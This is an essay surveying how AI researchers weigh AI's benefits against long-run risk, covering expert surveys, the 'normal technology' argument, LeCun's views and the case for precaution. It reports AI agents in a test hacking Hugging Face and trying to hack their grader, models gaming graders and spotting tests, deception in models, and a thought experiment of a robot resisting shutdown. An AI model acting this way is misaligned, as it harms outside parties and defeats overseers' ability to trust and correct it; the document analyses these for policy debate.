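# How AI researchers in different countries weigh near-term benefits against long-run risk

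## Two questions: how capable AI is, and what policy should put first

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable today's systems are. They also disagree about whether governments should first help people use the technology or guard against its dangers. Public debate tends to treat these as one dispute, so people assume that a researcher who calls current AI immature opposes regulation and that one who expects rapid progress supports a slowdown. Two widely signed open letters on AI safety brought the argument to a large audience in 2023, and surveys have become a common way to find out what AI experts think.

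A *maturity claim* is a claim about how capable and reliable current AI systems are, and how far they are from human-level ability. Tests of existing systems can settle part of it. The rest is a forecast, usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Someone may be right about present reliability and wrong about the forecast, because a system that makes elementary mistakes today can still belong to a line of systems that is improving quickly.

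A *policy priority* is a judgement about what to do. People who put *opportunity first* want policy mainly to speed the development and use of AI, and to deal with harms as they appear. *Precaution* means acting to prevent a serious harm before there is firm evidence that it will happen. It can apply to harms as ordinary as a biased hiring tool, and to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

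No maturity claim yields a policy priority by itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organization RAND, point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and reach different conclusions, because each also has objectives, constraints and a tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security against innovation differently. All four combinations have holders among AI researchers:

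| | Policy should first promote AI | Policy should first guard against its dangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Current AI is immature** | Human-level AI is far off, so early rules would burden useful products for the sake of remote harms. | Organizations already rely on systems that make serious errors, so strict rules should come before wider use. |
| **AI is advancing fast** | Powerful AI is close and its benefits are large, so delay is costly. | Capability is growing faster than the means of controlling it, so safeguards should come before more capable systems. |

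*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the results, published in 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place, as TechSpot reported. If every member answered every question, at least 53% both doubted scaling and prioritized the balance of risk and benefit, and at least 46% both doubted scaling and opposed a halt. These answers are loose measures of views on capability and policy, because someone may doubt scaling and still expect a new method soon, and opposing a halt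 is a weak form of putting opportunity first.

The evidence for the bottom row comes from a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues ran at University College London (UCL) in summer 2024. About half of their respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. These researchers were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and 5% of them named existential risk or the control of AI as their chief worry, compared with 1% of the others. Respondents could call AGI inevitable without expecting it soon, but the belief evidently goes with both a wish for faster development and concern about the risks.

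A survey can also ask the policy question separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces results from one that asked people when humanity should build AGI, with four possible answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents could choose any of these without taking a view on when AGI will be feasible.

### Reading a survey figure

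Suppose a researcher invites 20 forecasters to a survey and five reply. The *response rate* is 25%. Each of the five gives a *50% year* for AGI, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. Their answers are 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2200. The *median*, the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 2040. The *mean*, the sum of the answers divided by five, is 2073, which is later than four of the five answers. If the last forecaster had answered 2400 instead of 2200, the mean would rise to 2113 and the median would stay at 2040.

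In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only make the mean later. Respondents could also answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, although 16.5% of respondents chose "never" when asked for the year for a 90% chance.

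A 50% year is also different from a predicted date. A forecaster whose 50% year is 2040 may see a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 and a 10% chance of still not having reached it by 2090. Some published 50% years come from an average of fitted curves rather than the median of people's answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%.

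A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently, which is hard to find out. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of their non-respondents and got three more replies, too few to show whether the non-respondents' views differed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of the field, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Response rates also depend on what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and give a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the number invited.

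### Who counts as an expert

Whoever designs a survey decides who is an expert before anyone has answered, and Müller and Bostrom's results show how much can hang on it. They approached four groups in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% year | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
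| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI participants already believed that the field should pursue general intelligence directly, and they were the most likely to reply. They supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median of 2040 is also the overall median. The other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later.

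Most of the large surveys since then have sampled people who publish. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. These researchers know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues describe them as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Any such skew may not matter much for the risk figures, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely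 bad outcome was.

The UCL team drew a broader sample from people who had posted preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for a journal. The sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

People inside AI companies see new systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organization, credits company leaders with the best view of the next generation of models and the best recent record, but notes that they have an incentive to talk up their own work. Yet Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported in September 2026 that laboratory researchers routinely discuss odds of catastrophe of 10% or more. Within a laboratory, such a number can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology,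 while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm. In the UCL survey, however, researchers employed by firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk. In a Delphi study, a panel typically answers in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. The panel came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). These specialists know the arguments about risk better than most machine-learning authors do, but presumably many of them chose the work because they already found the risks serious.

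Other surveys add economists, who study how fast businesses adopt technology, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. That record comes mainly from near-term events, and 80,000 Hours doubts that the skill carries over to radically new events decades ahead.

Profession may matter less than this list suggests. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the first results from a panel of AI experts, reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the gap was between people who had gathered around a particular goal and everyone else. That suggests looking at how respondents came to be in a sample before looking at their job titles.

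### From single polls to repeated panels

Polls of AI researchers predate the present debate. Müller and Bostrom describe one from 1972, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 meeting to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought machines would never do so. Polls at specialist conferences in 2009 and 2011 reached 21 and 35 people. For their own poll, Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample and wording close enough to the earlier polls to allow comparison.

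In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sought what he considered a more accurate picture of leading researchers' opinion by having the AAAI write to 193 of its Fellows (MIT Technology Review, 2016). He asked when superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies: nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni took this as a rebuttal, but he had asked a different question from Müller and Bostrom, as well as different experts. The most cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median of 2050 for machines at roughly human level. Superintelligence would come later still, so a person with that view would have chosen "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form.

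Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that superintelligence was no threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published in MIT Technology Review, argued that a catastrophe can't be ignored just because most experts place it more than 25 years away. Etzioni had found evidence for a claim about how capable AI is and drawn a conclusion about policy from it. The reply leaves open how much effort a distant danger deserves now, which polls about timing can't determine.

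AI Impacts first surveyed conference authors the same year, and Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, conceded that experts in politics had forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. But it argued that long-run technical progress is often more regular than politics, and that pooling many forecasts improves on a random individual's. The surveys came to include questions about policy as well as dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 39% chose a faster pace than the current one, while 35% chose a slower one.

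O'Donovan and colleagues dropped numerical forecasts, arguing that questions about probabilities hide how varied and uncertain scientists' views are. They instead asked people what one thing worried them most. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) cautioned that their fieldwork ended in July 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

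Figures may change between separate surveys because different people answered. The AI Impacts sample grew from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Panels avoid this problem by questioning the same people again. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in summer 2025, and 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first round and the eighth, held in April and May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

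The eighth round also shows why a median year should be reported with its conditions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median year for that agreement, if it happens at all, was 2050. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of such agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

### Researchers and their governments

A country's official policy is poor evidence of what its researchers think, even where surveys reach few of them. American defence policy, for example, does not reflect the distrust of the military and opposition to weapons work that surveyed researchers have expressed. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 conference authors in September and October 2019 and asked how far they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest,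 on a scale from 0 to 3. Those doing research in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. Across the whole sample, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took up such work. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project.

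Survey evidence is thinner for China. Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents doing research there that they left those respondents' answers about the military out of the comparison. In the UCL survey, about 300 people, or 8% of those who named a country, worked in China, and the questionnaire was available only in English. Surveys also sort people by country in different ways. O'Donovan and colleagues asked where respondents work, while Grace and colleagues compared regions by where respondents took their first degree. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California is therefore counted under the United States in the first survey and under Asia in the second.

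## The case that AI is immature and policy should favour its use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have made the most developed case among researchers who put opportunity first. They published it in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that arrive over decades and that people can stay in control of.

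Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the neural-network methods behind today's AI, reaches similar policy conclusions from a different starting point. He thinks that language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. His argument would fail if language models reached that level anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on language models falling short, since they expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly" (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025).

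### Invention is fast and adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the language model, and companies turn them into products. People then start using the products, and eventually organizations rearrange jobs, training and sometimes the law around them. Narayanan said this last stage takes decades in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning. He said it had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs) early.

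Researchers who make this case use electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had laid out factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Turning a method into a product can also be slow when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. In medicine, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,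 so in testing it had partly been detecting that treatment had begun.

Many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan wrote on Substack in September 2026 that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. In his keynote, he estimated that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a team's output would rise by half.

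### Control without solving superintelligence

The usual worry about superintelligence is that AI will gain power by becoming more capable, and that people will then lose control of it. Many safety researchers take the gain in power as given and try to align powerful systems with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power. They reject the idea of a machine mind far superior to a human one because people use AI too, so they compare AI acting alone with people acting with its help.

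They back this with a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it did, controlling it would be much harder.

Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose are old ones from engineering and computer security. A system gets access only to what its task requires. Automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a safety limit, auditors test it before and during use, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

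They apply the same thinking to the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that no organization would give such a system that much power, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly would soon be taken out of use.

This works if behaviour in small jobs predicts behaviour in large ones. A deceptive system that behaves well until it has power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem" that developers can address by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. Much of their confidence about control therefore depends on developers still being able to detect deception as systems get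 better at it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, ordinary security would have prevented the hack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a leading company with every reason to get its security right had failed to do so. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that market forces will often give companies enough incentive to prevent accidents, and strengthens their proviso that regulation should fill the gaps.

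### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI wherever it starts. In phishing, for example, criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Making it refuse would hurt the marketer, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences in email filters, browsers and staff training instead.

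Many of their proposals would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on how criminals actually use AI. They acknowledge that others carry risks. Releasing powerful models openly would spread the means of defence and keep the market competitive, but it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

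They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Enforcement, they argue, would have to become ever more intrusive because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also reject the practice of multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause to decide whether a restriction is worthwhile. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. They add that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

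Since benefits depend on adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to speed it up by training workers, opening public data and improving the electricity grid. Regulation can also help adoption. American drone use grew quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements in 2016, and a 2000 law giving electronic signatures legal force did much to help online commerce. Unlike those who see regulation mainly as a burden, Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and adoption a false one.

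### LeCun's argument against language models

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues. LeCun thinks this doesn't give it enough understanding of the physical world to predict the effects of its own actions. He wants AI to have a *world model*, an internal model of its surroundings that it can use to predict what happens next. The system could then plan by predicting the outcome of several possible actions and choosing the best one.

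Text is relatively easy to predict because it comes from a limited vocabulary. Data from cameras and robots is messier, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns a simplified representation of a scene and uses it to make predictions at that level of detail. If a glass were sliding off a table, such a system would ideally predict that the glass will break without working out where each shard will land.

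LeCun's view of language models shifted little over 2026. At the VivaTech conference in June, he said that improving them could be one way forward, though "kind of a slow way". In September he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they were not a viable route to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Most of the AAAI members surveyed in 2025 likewise doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. In Seoul in October, LeCun said that AI mostly replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Software development is a large exception, because AI companies build their next models with software.

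LeCun opposes calls to slow AI development, describes an AI takeover as science fiction and says that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He told Forlini that company leaders who warn of extinction frighten the public and damage their own industry. LeCun and his rivals have equally obvious commercial interests on opposite sides of the dispute. His start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion on the premise that those rivals are on the wrong path.

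However, other systems, including LeCun's own, may not share the weaknesses of language models. He hopes that AMI's systems will anticipate the results of their actions, plan, and perhaps get "all the way to human intelligence". If he succeeds, the limits he finds in today's chatbots will no longer protect anyone. He answers that AI advances gradually and field by field, so no system will suddenly be able to dominate people. His criticism of language models doesn't establish this forecast about the pace of progress.

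### The cost of delay and the advantage to large firms

Delaying AI also harms people. If AI helps to find a treatment, each month of delay hurts those who fall ill before it arrives. Delay also harms pupils who could have had better teaching and workers who could have earned more. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, fears that alarm about AI improving itself will lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he compares this to the climate movement, parts of which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

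Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as a historical example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, because criminals would use encryption too. Officials could foresee that criminal use more easily than the industries encryption would later support. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

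The harm done by a delay depends on what is holding the benefits back. If a cure needs a model that nobody has built, postponing the model by six months postpones the cure by six months, however long the clinical trials take. But Narayanan argues that most of AI's economic potential is already present in existing models and is unrealised because hospitals, offices and regulators are slow to adapt. On that view, a pause in building stronger models would delay relatively few benefits for now, while rules that kept hospitals from using the current ones would delay many. His account of slow adoption is therefore a better argument against obstacles to use than against limits on frontier development.

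Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, similarly distinguishes between a technology and its uses. He gives the example of an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argues that governments should regulate those products rather than the motor. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. In 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

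Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, criticized the same bill in Fortune in August 2024. She argued that developers would stop sharing their models if they might be held responsible for what strangers did with them, and that universities and small companies would lose the models they depend on. Li did not oppose all regulation, and in 2025 she helped lead an expert report for California's governor that recommended transparency requirements, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

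Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that concentration weakens security. If most products run on a few companies' models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Independent researchers also lose the access they need to find the flaws. These arguments apply most strongly to licences, which a large company can obtain far more easily than a university laboratory can. They apply much less to reporting duties that cover only the biggest developers. Some companies opposed the California bill to protect their own interests, so evidently not all businesses see such rules as a shield against competition.

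### Does "immature now" mean "slow later"?

The best evidence of immaturity concerns reliability. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. The usual tests don't distinguish between two kinds of agent that score 70%. One completes the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task it tries, and therefore only a 17% chance of doing one task correctly five times in a row.

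None of this determines how fast AI will improve. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and the company's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof falls within the exception LeCun had made for mathematics, but it shows how quickly a field can advance once AI becomes good at it.

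*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version, could speed everything up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the assessment shortly before its stock-market launch and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. According to Ball, other sceptics pointed out that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that immature systems must improve slowly.

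AI could speed up its own improvement without setting off runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement leads to another one a fifth as large. The total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, or 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter to the original gain as the further improvements shrink toward zero. Naam grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

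Narayanan responds that even successful self-improvement would leave most obstacles in place. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also thinks creative research is far from being automated, because nobody knows how to score creativity automatically and so train a system towards it. But he said in the keynote that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and he and Kapoor concede in the 2025 guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

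Narayanan's view of what to regulate has since shifted. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought AI's risks came mainly from its deployment and that regulators were right to concentrate on use. By September 2026 he was arguing that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without meaningful human oversight, was a more important and practical target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. He argued that people remain in control as long as they can step in at enough points in the process, and that full self-improvement could remove those points. Although Ball worries about overreach, he also wants laws that keep people in control of AI development.

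### Can defences be ready in time?

Slow adoption of AI by organisations does little to protect against attackers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but disagreed with their view of safety. He thought that AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas, and that this justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers.

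Kapoor and Narayanan have some grounds for optimism. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than outsiders do. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI wrote the instructions. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't promise a smooth transition. In the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

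Slow institutions, however, delay defences as well as benefits. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may be no quicker to replace its insecure computers. Resilience also requires a lot from government, including new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They attribute this to procedures and veto points that have built up over decades, which make a single presidential order look attractive by comparison.

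They reply that restricting access would leave the country worse off when the restrictions failed. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so restrictions can't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long, and a country that had relied on them would have no other protection in place. They see some value in milder steps, such as testing models before release, because these give defenders time to prepare. That time helps only if someone uses it to fix the hospitals and power grids, and their own account of American government gives little reason to expect that.

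## The case for precaution before more capable systems arrive

LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both want governments to guard against advanced AI before anyone has proved that it is dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, has argued along the same lines since the mid-2010s. In steps, the argument runs:

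1. AI is advancing quickly, and nobody can reliably say when a particular ability will arrive.
2. Developers have only imperfect methods for making a system do what they intend.
3. People could not undo some of the failures of a very capable system.
4. Safety research and legislation take years.
5. Anyone who waits for proof of danger may therefore start too late, so the work has to begin earlier.

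The argument requires only that catastrophe be probable enough to justify some effort, not that today's systems be capable of causing one. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute the third step, because they expect a dangerous system to fail first in small jobs, where people can still correct it.

### From fast progress to early action

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. By November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind today's chatbots, was citing a test of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. AI systems had done fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year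 earlier and around 40% by then, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Uncertainty about the pace of progress is a reason to prepare, but if progress levels off, some early rules will have been a waste.

Russell illustrates the second step with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, in his words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The problem is that its goal leaves out everything else people care about, and a more capable robot would be better at pursuing that goal. Hinton said in Toronto in November that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

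Christiano thinks current training methods create this problem. Developers reward a model for high scores, so training favours whatever earns them, including cheating that the graders miss. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach the model to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face fits this account. OpenAI was running its agents through a cybersecurity test, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. LeCun's view is that the agents did what people asked of them, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Both are partly right, because OpenAI wanted a good score and the agents pursued one by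 means that nobody wanted, much like Russell's robot.

The third step in the argument is that some mistakes may be permanent. Axios reported that Christiano wrote in September that if people build superintelligence without better alignment (ways of making AI pursue what people intend), "we will permanently lose control of it". That is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, but developers already can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

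The last argument for precaution is that safety research and lawmaking both take time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, how long they have to do it still matters. Lawmakers are even slower, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. When he and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, the House of Representatives had one week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were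 still no new laws eleven weeks later.

### The evidence dilemma

AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its harms takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence.

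Neither edition recommends a policy. Narayanan, Hinton and Russell are senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kapoor belongs to its writing group. That edition doesn't necessarily represent their views, but their involvement suggests that much of the disagreement is about what to do with the evidence.

That evidence is solid for harms from AI-generated media and for the discovery of software flaws. It is weaker for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess this risk. They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They drew on work published before December 2025, more than seven months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The hack does not meet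 their definition of loss of control, but the agents involved acted autonomously in ways their developer had not intended.

Waiting to take precautions may not produce better evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Reassuring test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be, and the problem could get worse as models improve.

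Developers can handle the dilemma by deciding in advance which safeguard they will add if a test finds a certain ability. A stricter approach requires them to produce evidence of safety before they release anything. Several companies moved towards this in 2025, when they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons and released them with additional safeguards. Governments can also require companies to disclose test results and report incidents, which produces evidence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor support compulsory incident reporting too, so the two camps agree on at least this precaution.

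Supporters of precaution often say that a mistaken law, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. Repeal is harder than that suggests, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn about entrenched rules. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze, uses the language model GPT-2 as an example of a false alarm. In 2019, OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version for fear of fake news and spam, and today the model looks primitive. That mistake did little harm because OpenAI released the model within the year, but Congress might not have reversed a law so quickly. The example supports safeguards with clear triggers and expiry dates more than it supports doing nothing.

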